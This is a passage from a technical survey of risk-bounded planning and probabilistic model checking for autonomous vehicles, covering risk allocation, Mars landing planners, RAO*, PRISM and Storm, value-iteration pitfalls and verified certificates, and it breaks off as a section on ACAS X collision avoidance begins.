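A chance constraint can apply to each moment separately or to a whole mission. In *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), Ono and Williams explain the difference with a racing car. A limit on the probability of hitting the wall at each instant is easy to compute with, but the driver cares about the probability of a crash anywhere between the start and the finish.

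The difficulty is that this probability is not a sum over steps, whereas the linear programme and the Bellman equation both work with sums. A vehicle that strays into a forbidden zone at step 3 and again at step 7 has failed once, but a running total counts two failures. (Adding a note of any past failure to the state removes the double counting, at the price of up to twice as many states.)

Ono and colleagues use a simple inequality instead, known as Boole's inequality or the union bound:

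Pr(failure at some step) ≤ Pr(failure at step 1) + … + Pr(failure at step N)

If the step risks are right and the planner keeps the sum on the right under the cap, the true probability on the left is under it as well. The sum can overestimate the risk, which may make the planner too cautious and reduce reward. When failures at different steps are independent, the overestimate is very small. Twenty steps at 0.05% each add up to 1%, and the true probability of at least one failure is 0.995%. The overestimate is larger when failures occur together. If the vehicle fails either at all twenty steps or at none, the true probability is only 0.05%, so the sum is twenty times the true risk and the planner is more cautious than the cap requires.

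### Spending the risk where it buys most

The sum leaves open how much of the cap each step receives. This matters because every step's share determines a safety margin. Suppose the error in a vehicle's position follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. To keep the probability of crossing a boundary below δ, the planned path has to stay at least

m(δ) = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

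away from it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. No margin brings the probability to zero, because the bell curve never quite ends.

With a cap of 1% over 20 steps and one boundary to avoid at each, an even split gives every step 0.05% and a margin of 3.29 standard deviations. If two of the steps pass through narrow gaps and the other 18 cross open ground, the planner can keep the same cap but give each gap 0.45%, which leaves 0.1% for the rest, or about 0.0056% each. The margin then drops to 2.61 standard deviations in the gaps and rises to about 3.9 on open ground, where there is room for it. If the standard deviation is one metre and the gaps allow only three metres of clearance, the planner can get through with the uneven split but not with the even one.

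Ono and Williams call this risk allocation, and their algorithm finds a good split by repeating a few steps:

1. Start with an even split of the risk.
2. Turn each share into a margin and compute the best path that respects the margins. With the uncertainty folded into the margins, this is an ordinary optimisation problem without probabilities.
3. Find the steps at which the path stays clear of its margin. These steps are not using all their risk, so reduce their shares towards the risk they actually run.
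4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps at which the path presses against its margin.
5. Compute the path again, and stop when it no longer improves.

No round can make the path worse, because the previous round's path is still allowed after step 3, and step 4 only loosens margins.

In their tests, 237 randomly generated problems with ten time steps and a cap of 5%, the aim was to keep a simple vehicle between two boundaries with as little control effort as possible. The averages were:

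| Method | Control effort | Computing time | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 3.78% |
| Risk allocation by a standard optimiser, 300 rounds | 0.0978 | 26.4 s | 1.83% |
| Ellipsoidal bound, an older cautious method | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | under 0.001% |
| Particle control, based on random samples | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 2.81% |

The plan made with the ellipsoidal bound used almost four times as much effort as the one made with risk allocation, because it was safer than required. Particle control found nearly as good a path as risk allocation, but it took over 600 times as long, and with a finite number of samples it does not guarantee that the cap holds. Risk allocation does guarantee this for a vehicle with linear dynamics and normally distributed errors of known size. It is not guaranteed to find the best split of the risk, but in these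 tests it usually matched or beat the standard optimiser, which Ono and Williams ran for a fixed number of rounds.

In the same year, *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) applied risk allocation to choosing the depth of an underwater vehicle. The planners in both papers produce a fixed plan rather than a policy, so they have to run again to react to events during execution.

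### Landing on Mars under a cap

Ono and colleagues wanted a policy, one that a spacecraft could store as a table and consult during a landing that takes less time than a radio signal needs to reach Earth. Their method combines the sum of step risks with the price of risk:

1. Choose a trial penalty λ for each step spent in a forbidden state.
2. Compute the best policy for that penalty with the Bellman equation.
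3. Add up the step risks of that policy.
4. If the sum is above the cap, raise the penalty. If it is below, lower it. Repeat until the penalty is as low as the cap allows.

People set the limit on risk, and the computer searches for the penalty that enforces it.

Their main test was a simulated Mars landing on a two-kilometre square of real terrain, divided into four million one-metre cells. The lander could shift its predicted landing point three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and a random error followed each correction. Landing on a slope or a rock counted as a failure. The planner minimised the distance the rover would have to drive after landing to visit a set number of the nine science targets. *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, an earlier paper by Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, had treated the landing and the drive in the same way, as four successive decisions,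 to help engineers compare designs for a rover then proposed for 2018.

| Cap on failure | Computed risk | Expected drive | Penalty the search settled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 911 m |

Tightening the cap on risk a hundredfold added less than eight metres to the expected drive, because a landing spot near another science target had fewer obstacles.

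The middle row shows the two-route problem again in a realistic setting. As the penalty rises past about 800, the best aiming point jumps from one science target to another, and the risk drops from above 0.1% to 0.016% with no values in between. The non-random policy therefore leaves most of its 0.1% risk allowance unused. Choosing between the targets by coin toss could save at most the unused risk multiplied by the penalty, (0.001 − 0.00016) × 801, or about 0.67 metres of driving.

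The paper also measures how much the sum of step risks overestimates the failure rate, in a separate test where a vehicle crosses a map with obstacles. With caps of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the sums were 8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09%, and the failure rates in 10,000 simulated runs were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%. The last rate is about six failures, too few to rule out a true rate slightly above 0.1%. The assurance that the cap holds therefore comes from the inequality, and the simulations mainly show that little reward was wasted. Neither the inequality nor the simulations test whether the model of the errors is accurate.

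In a similar simulation of a Moon landing, with a 10% cap on risk, Ono and colleagues varied the length of the journey. A slower trajectory lets the lander come down more steeply, which shrinks the area it might land in. Allowing 100 days rather than 10 cut the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres. Holding the risk fixed in this way lets engineers see how much a change to the mission helps.

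A run on the Mars terrain took about three minutes on a desktop computer and used an average of 16 trial penalties. That is fast enough to prepare a table on the ground, but the method assumes the vehicle knows its own state exactly.

### RAO* and planning with a hidden state

A vehicle with noisy sensors has to plan with a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) developed a search algorithm for this setting called RAO* ("risk-bounded AO*"), named after the older search method AO*. RAO* finds the best non-random policy for a POMDP with a chance constraint and a fixed number of steps.

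They work with the execution risk of a policy, which is the probability of breaking the constraint now or at any later step. Adding up the risks of each step would overstate it. If the present step has risk r, and a vehicle that survives it faces risk r′ afterwards, the total is r + (1 − r) · r′. Two steps at 10% each give 19%, whereas adding them gives 20%. The difference matters only when the risks are large.

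RAO* builds a tree of possible actions and observations and uses two estimates to avoid exploring all of it. An optimistic estimate of the reward still available along each branch directs the search to promising branches. An optimistic estimate of the risk still to come, which is never too high, identifies branches that cannot be made safe enough. If a branch already carries a risk of 0.8% and must add at least another 0.3%, it cannot meet a cap of 1%, so the algorithm discards it without exploring it further. Santana and colleagues tested RAO* on restoring electricity after a fault in a power network and on directing an autonomous science vehicle.

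Santana's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, built RAO* into a larger system called CLARK, which also schedules activities of uncertain duration. CLARK addresses part of the challenge from 2002 and adds a cap on risk.

*Vulcan* (2018) notes that RAO* is fast when its estimates are good, but that good estimates are hard to get in an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, RAO* goes through every possible policy. Vulcan's own method uses random trial runs and needs only a rough idea of which action is sensible in each state. In its worst case it explores every state, but there are far fewer states than policies.

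RAO*'s other weakness is that it can choose an unsafe policy if it has to stop early, as a planner on a moving vehicle might. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) constructs a case in which one branch is still unexplored when the algorithm stops, and its optimistic estimate of the risk there is zero. The policy that looks best at that point has a true risk of 3/4, above the cap of 2/3. An estimate that is never too high lets the planner discard branches without losing a good one, but showing that an unfinished policy is safe requires an estimate that is never too low. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps upper bounds on risk, treats the explored part of the tree as a constrained MDP and solves it with the linear programme, which may produce a randomised policy.

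### Lucky runs, fresh starts and the choice of cap

A policy can meet a cap on expected damage while exceeding it after some observations, because lower expected damage after other observations brings the average down. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave that can take tunnel A, which offers more reward, or tunnel B. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels, and expected damage is capped at 5. Suppose a sensor that is right 80% of the time indicates rocks. The expected damage in tunnel A is now 8. Tunnel B is still available, but the best policy enters tunnel A. It meets the cap because the sensor was equally likely to indicate clear ground, in which case the expected damage would have been 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is 5.

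Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It comes from how the problem is posed, so a better algorithm will not remove it. Banning randomised policies doesn't remove it either, because this policy is already deterministic.

The same example shows why a constrained planner may depart from its original policy when it replans. If the rover replans after the bad reading, with the cap of 5 applied afresh, it chooses tunnel B. The original policy was worth 12 and choosing tunnel B at the outset is worth 10, but setting out for tunnel A and then replanning is worth less than either. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) had already found that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem can violate Bellman's principle, which requires the rest of an optimal policy to be optimal from whatever state the vehicle has reached.

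Good luck also causes problems if the planner resets its risk cap. Suppose a vehicle has a 1% cap for two dangerous passages, and its policy takes a 0.9% risk on the first. If the vehicle gets through and the planner starts again with a fresh 1%, it will choose a riskier route through the second passage. If it uses the whole 1%, the risk of the full trip, seen from the start, becomes 1.9%. If a planner renews a 1% cap every day for 100 days and uses all of it each time, the chance of losing the vehicle is 63%.

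Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the cap at every step. The expected cost of the vehicle's past actions, as estimated when it took them, plus the expected cost of the rest of the mission, must always stay within the original limit. A vehicle that gets through a risky stretch safely gains no extra allowance, and one that gets a bad reading can't exceed the limit because other possible readings would have been better. With this rule Bellman's principle holds again, and at least one optimal policy never randomises. In the cave example, the rule lowers the reward by 2 units out of 12. In the two-route example, it forbids route B, since a rover that has drawn that route faces a 3% risk, and the expected reward falls from 72.4 to 60. On larger test problems, Ho and colleagues report rewards competitive with those of the ordinary cap.

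A drawback of limiting risk over the whole mission is that a vehicle which has survived the first passage then gives up reward because of a danger that is over. A team can instead limit the risk from each moment onwards, but it can't then quote the same figure for the whole mission.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets a stricter rule, under which the cost must stay within budget at all times on every run. Randomised policies then do no better than deterministic ones, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, and with two or more budgets, so is finding any policy that keeps to them. The rule suits energy or data storage, where the vehicle can measure what it has used, but not the risk of a crash under normally distributed errors, where every policy has some chance of failing. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*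 (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2022) offers an intermediate rule, which requires a safety condition on the vehicle's belief to hold with an adjustable level of confidence. At its strictest setting, this rule is close to an ordinary chance constraint.

The user has to choose the risk limit, because no algorithm supplies it. In Ono's 2012 thesis, *Robust, goal-directed plan execution with bounded risk*, for example, a user might ask a vehicle to reach a place within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001% probability of failure. Users can easily specify such a number without knowing what it implies. Spirit and Opportunity were nearly identical rovers, but the tolerated risk of a failed landing was 9% for one and 4% for the other.

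A team can test a cap on risk by comparing the penalty for failure that the cap implies with the value it places on the vehicle. In the two-route example, a 1% cap is right only if the team values the rover at about 1,379 units, or 14 successful trips down route B. If the team values it at 5,000, the cap is too loose, because the team should never use route B. In the Mars simulation, a 1% cap implied that a failed landing was no worse than 725 metres of extra driving, which no space agency would accept as the value of a lander. The figure is so low because safer ground was close by and reaching it added only a few metres of driving. A team that saw this figure would have good reason to tighten the cap.

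## Checking policies by exhaustive calculation, 2001–2025

A cap on expected cost limits how much of something happens over a mission, but many rules concern the order of events, such as "never enter the zone, and reach the dock before the battery falls below 20%". In probabilistic model checking, a program takes an MDP and a rule of this kind, written in temporal logic, and computes the probability that the rule holds, accounting for every sequence of events in the model.

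The earliest algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), researchers first used them to show that randomised algorithms were correct, and users later turned to computing policies, above all for robots. PRISM, which appeared in 2001, is probably the most widely used tool, and Storm is a newer alternative.

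### From a rule to a probability

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes a single run of a system. It is the notation that the Remote Agent team used with SPIN, usually written with letters: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The formula "a U b" means that b happens at some point and that a holds until then. The rule about the dock becomes

G ¬zone ∧ (¬low U dock)

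where "low" means that the battery is below 20%. Writing the rule down exposes a small ambiguity. This formula accepts a vehicle whose battery drops below 20% on the very step at which it docks. A team that objects to this can replace "dock" with "dock ∧ ¬low".

The model checker then works in four stages:

1. It translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and remembers only what matters to the rule. Here the automaton has three states: under way, docked and failed. Entering the zone always leads to "failed", and so does a low battery before docking. A run obeys the rule if it reaches "docked" and stays there.
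2. It combines the automaton with the MDP. Each state of the combined model, the product, is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the vehicle and q a state of the automaton. Every action updates both.
3. It searches the product for states from which success is certain or impossible. This requires only the pattern of possible moves and no arithmetic on probabilities.
4. It solves the remaining states with the Bellman equation, replacing the rewards with a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

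V(s, q) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, q′)

In an invented example, an underwater vehicle can take a short channel, which leads to the dock with probability 0.9 and sweeps the vehicle into a forbidden zone with probability 0.1. It can also take a longer route past a buoy, where it arrives with a strong battery with probability 0.7 and a weak one otherwise. With a strong battery it always docks in time. If the battery is weak, it can hold its course, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or cut a corner near the zone, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The longer route can therefore succeed with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, compared with 0.9 for the channel. The best policy is to go past the buoy and cut the corner only if the battery is weak.

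The product also supplies any memory the policy needs. If the rule is "take a sample, then dock", the vehicle may have to turn left at a junction before sampling and right afterwards. The vehicle's position is the same both times, but the automaton's state differs, so the policy can specify a different turn each time.

More complicated rules may concern what happens for ever, such as "return to the charger again and again". The automaton then accepts or rejects a run according to which of the automaton's states the run visits infinitely often. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) state that the computation needed grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Mission rules are usually short, so the size of the MDP tends to be the obstacle.

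### The syntax of PCTL

PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, includes the required probability in the rule. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) define its syntax in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*:

φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p[ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ

A formula φ is true or false in a state, while ψ is true or false of a run. The letter a stands for a label such as "dock", ⋈ for one of the signs <, ≤, ≥ and >, p for a probability and k for a number of steps. Tools also accept U without a limit on steps, and F φ is short for "true U φ". For example,

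P≥0.95[¬zone U≤100 dock]

requires a probability of at least 95% that the vehicle docks within 100 steps and stays out of the zone until then.

In PCTL, every temporal operator needs its own probability operator P, so PCTL cannot express some rules that LTL can. However, PCTL allows one probability requirement inside another. For example, the formula P≥0.99[G P≥0.9[F≤10 haven]] requires at least a 99% probability that the vehicle always remains in states from which it has at least a 90% chance of reaching a safe haven within ten steps.

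PRISM accepts both styles. It also accepts queries in place of bounds, such as Pmax=?[¬zone U dock], which returns the highest probability with which any policy satisfies the formula. The operator R works the same way for expected reward, so R≥q[C≤k] requires an expected reward of at least q over k steps. For simple formulas like these, the checker needs no automaton.

### Checking a policy and computing one

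The vehicle in the example has three policies that do not randomise. The short channel succeeds with probability 0.90, the long way with a steady course 0.85, and the long way with the cut corner 0.94. Whether the specification "succeed with probability at least 0.9" holds depends on what the team asks:

- Does a given policy meet it? The short channel does.
- Does every policy meet it? No, because one of them achieves only 0.85.
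- Does any policy meet it, and which is best? Yes, and the best achieves 0.94.

Checking a given policy is the easiest of these tasks. The policy removes all choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a model with only probabilities. The checker then solves a set of linear equations over just the states that the policy can reach.

A result showing that every policy meets the safety constraint is the most useful to someone verifying a planner, because it covers any planner that chooses among the modelled actions, even one with bugs in its optimisation. Such a result is rarely available, because most interesting models contain some policy that leads straight into the zone.

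Synthesis means computing a policy that meets the specification, and engineers call the result "correct by construction". The policy needs no separate check as long as the tool computed it correctly and the vehicle executes the same table of actions.

When the planner makes some choices and its environment makes others, the right model is a stochastic game, in which the planner looks for a policy that works whatever the environment does. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, solves these games. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show results for a drone partly controlled by a human operator, where the trade-off between mission time and straying into restricted airspace changes with the operator's accuracy.

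A model checker also needs a model that matches the software. Izzo and colleagues generate this model automatically from an agent's program, written in a restricted form of English, rather than translating the code by hand as the Remote Agent group did. The programmer must still supply estimates of how likely each action is to succeed. The model is a Markov chain if each event can trigger at most one plan, and an MDP otherwise. While running, the agent can also query the model to compare the likely consequences of its options.

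### The most reward within a bound on failure

A multi-objective query asks for the best value of one quantity among the policies that satisfy conditions on others. For example:

maximise R[C≤500] subject to P≥0.99[G ¬crash]

asks for the most expected reward over 500 steps with at most a 1% chance of a crash. This is a constrained MDP whose constraint can be any temporal-logic rule. The tool first combines the MDP with the rule's automaton, and the best policy may again have to randomise.

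Repeating the query with different bounds gives a trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, which shows the best reward available at each level of risk. For the two routes to the crater, the curve is a straight line from 60 points at a risk of 0.1% to 100 points at 3%. Suppose a third route earns 75 points at a risk of 1.5%. Mixing the first two routes earns 79.3 points at the same risk, so the third route lies below the curve and a planner that randomises never uses it. A planner that may not randomise would choose it under a risk cap of 2%. With many policies, the curve is a chain of straight segments that flattens as the risk grows, because the planner first takes the risks that add the most reward per unit of risk.

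Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012) trace the trade-off curve between reward and safety by solving ordinary Markov decision processes (MDPs). Their method gives reward and safety fixed weights and finds the policy with the best weighted sum, which is a corner of the curve. It then draws a line between two known corners, sets the weights to match the line's slope and looks for a policy beyond the line. If there is none, the segment between those corners is part of the curve. Each round can use value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly and handles much larger models than linear programming does.

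A team can use the curve to see how much a cap would reduce expected reward before choosing one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduce such a curve for a mobile robot with three objectives: avoiding collisions, reaching the target and saving energy.

A query can also show that no policy meets the rules. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found a conflict in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a double white line. On a narrow road, an autonomous vehicle cannot get past a badly parked car without breaking one of these rules. A model checker would report a probability of zero for getting past while obeying both, but this result would not show which rule should take priority.

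Early work on robot control from temporal logic maximised only the probability of success. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, did this for a robot that discovers what is true of a region only when it arrives there. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, added a strict order of priorities for tasks that may turn out to be impossible. Their policy maximises the probability of finishing the task, then the progress made if it cannot be finished, and only then minimises cost. *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017) also covers tasks with zero probability of full success, and minimises cost under a limit on risk.

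### Drones, service robots and an underwater vehicle

In 2018 Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues published *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, which computes controllers for a small drone that searches a grid for objects and returns them to a depot. They began with a fixed controller that sweeps the grid row by row and recharges when the battery falls to a set level. They then let PRISM choose when to recharge to minimise the expected mission time. In six layouts on a seven-by-four grid, the mission time fell by between 39% and 60%, and the probability of success rose from about 95–96% to 97–99%. Under the computed policies, the drone recharged when it happened to be near its base, rather than waiting for the battery to run down.

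The comparison favours the computed policies because the objects' positions were constants in the model, so a policy could time its recharging around where the drone would find them. Giaquinta and colleagues hid these positions from their later controllers, which also choose the search path. They first tried a POMDP, but PRISM's prototype support for POMDPs did not scale. They then relied on the objects being placed at random. If k objects remain in n unexplored cells, the next unexplored cell holds one with probability k/n. Both numbers are known during the search, so an ordinary MDP is enough.

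| Mission | Grid | States | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, one object | 4 × 4 | 403,298 | 1.2 s |
| One drone, one object | 5 × 4 | 5,332,892 | 15 s |
| One drone, one object | 6 × 4 | 64,541,199 | 197 s |
| One drone, two objects | 6 × 4 | 149,723,921 | 515 s |
| Two drones that may wait at base, one object | 5 × 4 | 691,136,157 | 14,671 s |

Each additional column of four cells multiplies the number of states by 12 or 13, mainly because the model records whether the drone has explored each cell. The last problem, a grid of 20 cells, took about four hours.

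The growth in states also limits what engineers can model, which can reduce the reward. When Giaquinta and colleagues let the drone switch its sensors to low power over cells it had already searched, the expected mission time on the 4 × 4 grid fell from 24 to 20.5 units, but the number of states rose from about 400,000 to 27.6 million. On a larger grid, a team might have to leave out the low-power option to keep the model solvable.

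Service robots in buildings avoid fine grids. In *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019) represent a building as a network of a few important places. For each connection, a statistical model supplies the probability of getting through at a given time of day. A poster on this work by Lacerda and colleagues includes the rule

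(¬v0 U v1) ∧ (¬v0 U v6) ∧ (¬v0 U v18)

which sends the robot to places 1, 6 and 18 and keeps it out of place 0 until it has visited all three. The automaton has to remember which of the three places the robot has visited, which gives eight combinations, plus a state for failure. With ten places there would be 1,025 automaton states.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-running project that used these methods on robots in offices and care homes. The robots' own software repeated the multi-objective calculation as their maps changed. The probabilities come from past experience, so the guarantees hold only if events in the building remain as likely as they were before.

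*Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues, 2022) describes the underwater case, a trial in Loch Ness, Scotland. A small vehicle went on a 75-minute mission to collect data from five sensors by acoustic signal. It had no advance information about how much each sensor had recorded. Data about rare events was worth five times as much per byte as routine measurements, and the planner maximised the expected total value.

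The vehicle's true position under water is uncertain, which would normally call for a POMDP. Budd and colleagues instead defined its position by which sensors responded to its signals, which it can observe. PRISM solved the resulting MDP before the mission and produced a policy of about one gigabyte, which the vehicle stored as a database and queried at each decision.

In the loch, one run of the policy collected data worth 8,860, and one run of a fixed tour of the sensors collected data worth 5,256. The policy skipped the most distant sensor because it could collect more valuable data elsewhere in the remaining time. One run each is weak evidence, but 20 simulated runs of each method gave averages of 7,939 and 5,527. Budd and colleagues had tuned the simulator to match conditions in the trial. These results are evidence that PRISM can compute a valuable policy for a real vehicle, but they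 do not demonstrate safety, because the model contained a time limit and no temporal-logic rule about danger.

Each sensor in this model has six possible conditions, including "not yet contacted", so five sensors have 7,776 combinations and ten would have about 60 million. The total number of states is larger, because each state also includes the vehicle's position and the time.

### Too many states

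This multiplication is called state explosion. A modest description of a spacecraft, with ten variables of 20 levels each, has 20¹⁰ states. That is about 10¹³, or some 15,000 times as many as the largest drone model has. Storing one eight-byte number per state would take about 80 terabytes.

Some very large models are regular enough that a tool can store them in compressed form, as a diagram that represents many similar states at once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than 10¹⁰ states. Maps of real terrain and tables of battery levels and temperatures are much less regular.

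Abstraction merges states that differ only in details, so the model no longer records which of them the vehicle is in. The checker can treat this uncertainty as the move of an opponent, which gives a lower bound on the best probability of success, or of a helper, which gives an upper bound. If the lower bound meets the specification, the omitted detail was unnecessary. If the required probability lies between the bounds, the tool has to split some states and try again. Giaquinta and colleagues propose this for their drones, together with methods that exploit the symmetry of the grid.

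The networks of places used for service robots are also abstractions, but people chose them by hand. They provide no such bounds, and their accuracy must be validated. *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (2017), by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, first uses a coarse model to find the policies with the best trade-offs between expected time and optional goals, then keeps only the parts of a detailed, timed model that those policies use. This makes the detailed calculation feasible, though a better policy could lie in the discarded part. *CHiPS* (2025), by Hentges, Budd and colleagues, groups nearby locations into clusters and assembles approximate trade-off curves from solutions for the clusters.

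Statistical model checking avoids storing the states by simulating a policy many times and counting how often the rule holds. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the model has a thousand states or 10¹³. The method suits a planner that recomputes its plan during the mission, because the simulation can run the planner itself and doesn't need its policy written out as a table.

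Sampling requires many runs when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. Each run must also end, so rules about what happens forever are hard to check. The result covers only the simulated policy, whereas an exhaustive calculation can cover every possible policy.

### States the vehicle cannot see

Hidden states present a more fundamental difficulty. If the number of steps is unlimited, whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches the goal with probability at least p is undecidable, meaning that no program, however fast, can answer correctly in every case. The difficulty arises because anything the vehicle has ever observed may help it work out where it is, and no fixed amount of memory is always enough.

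In a small example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a grid of six cells has to reach a goal without entering a hazard, and two of the cells look identical to its sensors. A policy that always takes the same action in response to that reading cannot succeed, but one that moves east twice and then south can, because the second move makes it more likely that the robot has left the first of the two cells.

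The problem is decidable when the number of steps is fixed, which is why the risk-bounded planner RAO* fixes it. Another option is to limit the policy's memory, though a better policy might need more memory. PRISM and Storm can also compute upper and lower bounds on the answer. They treat the vehicle's belief as the state of a new MDP and, because there are infinitely many beliefs, work with a finite selection of them.

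Bounds on a policy's risk are often enough to verify it. If the cap on risk is 1% and the upper bound is 0.8%, the policy is safe in the model. If the upper bound is 1.3% and the lower bound is 0.6%, the tool can refine its selection and repeat the calculation, but it isn't guaranteed to reach an answer in reasonable time.

### A risk of 50% reported as 0.00005%

All these results assume that the checker's arithmetic is correct. Most tools use value iteration because it is fast and handles large models. To find the probability of loss, it starts with an estimate of zero for every state except loss, applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, and stops when the estimates barely change.

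A small change does not mean that an estimate is close to the truth. Suppose a rover waits in a state that it leaves with a probability of one in a million per step, half the time to be lost and half the time to recover. If a step lasts a second, the wait lasts about 12 days on average. The rover must eventually leave, so the true probability of loss is 50%. If xₙ is the estimate after n rounds, value iteration computes

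xₙ₊₁ = 0.999999 · xₙ + 0.0000005, with x₀ = 0

The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005. A tool set to stop when no estimate changes by more than a millionth, a common setting, would stop there and report a risk of 0.00005%. A team that caps risk at 1% would then approve the policy, even though it loses half its rovers.

Some tools use the relative change instead, and stop when the estimate grows by less than a millionth of its own value in one round. In this example that takes about 693,000 rounds, and the tool reports a risk of 25%, half the true figure. Both errors make the mission look safer than it is, because the estimates of loss approach the true value from below.

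Interval iteration adds a second sequence, which starts from 1 and approaches the true value from above. It stops only when the two sequences are close together. In the example, the first round gives a range from 0.0000005 to 0.9999995, which is correct but too wide to be of much use. Narrowing the range to a width of one millionth takes about 13.8 million rounds. An exact method solves the equation x = 0.999999x + 0.0000005 directly and gets 0.5, but exact arithmetic can be slow on large models because the fractions become very long.

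The upper sequence can get stuck above the true probability of reaching the goal. If a state has a "wait" action that always leaves the vehicle where it is, an upper estimate of 1 for that state never falls, because waiting leads back to a state with estimate 1. The tool therefore first finds end components, which are groups of states in which the vehicle can remain indefinitely, and merges each into a single state without the loop.

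### Certificates and verified solvers

Interval iteration corrects the method, but the program that implements it can still contain errors. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list four sources of error in model checkers: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, arithmetic rounding, and faults in third-party software that the checker calls. They propose supplying each answer with a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can use to confirm the answer.

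For an upper bound on risk, the certificate is just a proposed probability x(s) for each state. Let B(x) be the result of applying the Bellman equation to these numbers once. If

B(x) ≤ x in every state

then the true probability is at most x(s) everywhere. The reason is short. Value iteration from zero starts below x. Applying the equation to smaller numbers never gives larger results, so each round stays below B(x), and therefore below x. The rounds converge to the true probability, which cannot exceed x either.

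For the waiting rover with a proposed bound of 51%, one application gives 0.999999 × 0.51 + 0.0000005 = 0.50999999, which is below 0.51, so the bound is valid. For the false answer of 0.0000005, one application gives about 0.000001, which is larger, so the check rejects that answer.

A certificate for a lower bound, such as a guaranteed chance of reaching the dock, must satisfy the opposite inequality. That inequality alone would, as before, allow a probability of 1 for a vehicle that waits forever. The certificate therefore also gives each state a number of steps within which the dock is reachable, and it must assign a probability of zero to any state without a finite number. Chatterjee and colleagues give similar conditions for expected rewards, so a certificate can cover both the reward and the risk of a computed policy.

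They added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because rounding errors broke the inequalities. It helped to round the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up, and to move each estimate only part of the way to its new value. An exact method and the best version of interval iteration together solved and certified 396 of the problems. The exact method typically took up to twice as long with certificates as without, and interval iteration about 1.5 to 4 times as long. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new code during development.

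The program that checks the certificates could itself be wrong, so Chatterjee and colleagues verified it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They proved that a valid certificate implies the stated bounds, then used Isabelle to generate an executable checker from the verified definitions. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its results.

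Their proofs extend earlier work in Isabelle, including a 2023 paper in which Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified programs for solving MDPs. A verified solver needs no certificate, because the proof covers all its answers, but every improvement in speed requires new proofs. With a verified checker, engineers can use any fast solver. If the solver makes a mistake, the checker rejects the certificate and the team has no answer, which is safer than a wrong one.

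Certification still covers only moderately large models. Storm usually produced certificates within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time on those with more than ten million, and the largest drone model has 691 million states. The verified part of the process begins only after Storm has turned the engineers' description into a table of states and probabilities, so if Storm translates a line incorrectly, the checker will certify a correct answer about the wrong MDP.

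## Collision avoidance for aircraft computed by a planner, 2008 onwards

ACAS X is probably the fullest public example of an optimised policy that several groups have checked in different ways. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens within about 40 seconds, advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The advice comes from a table that engineers compute in advance by solving an MDP.

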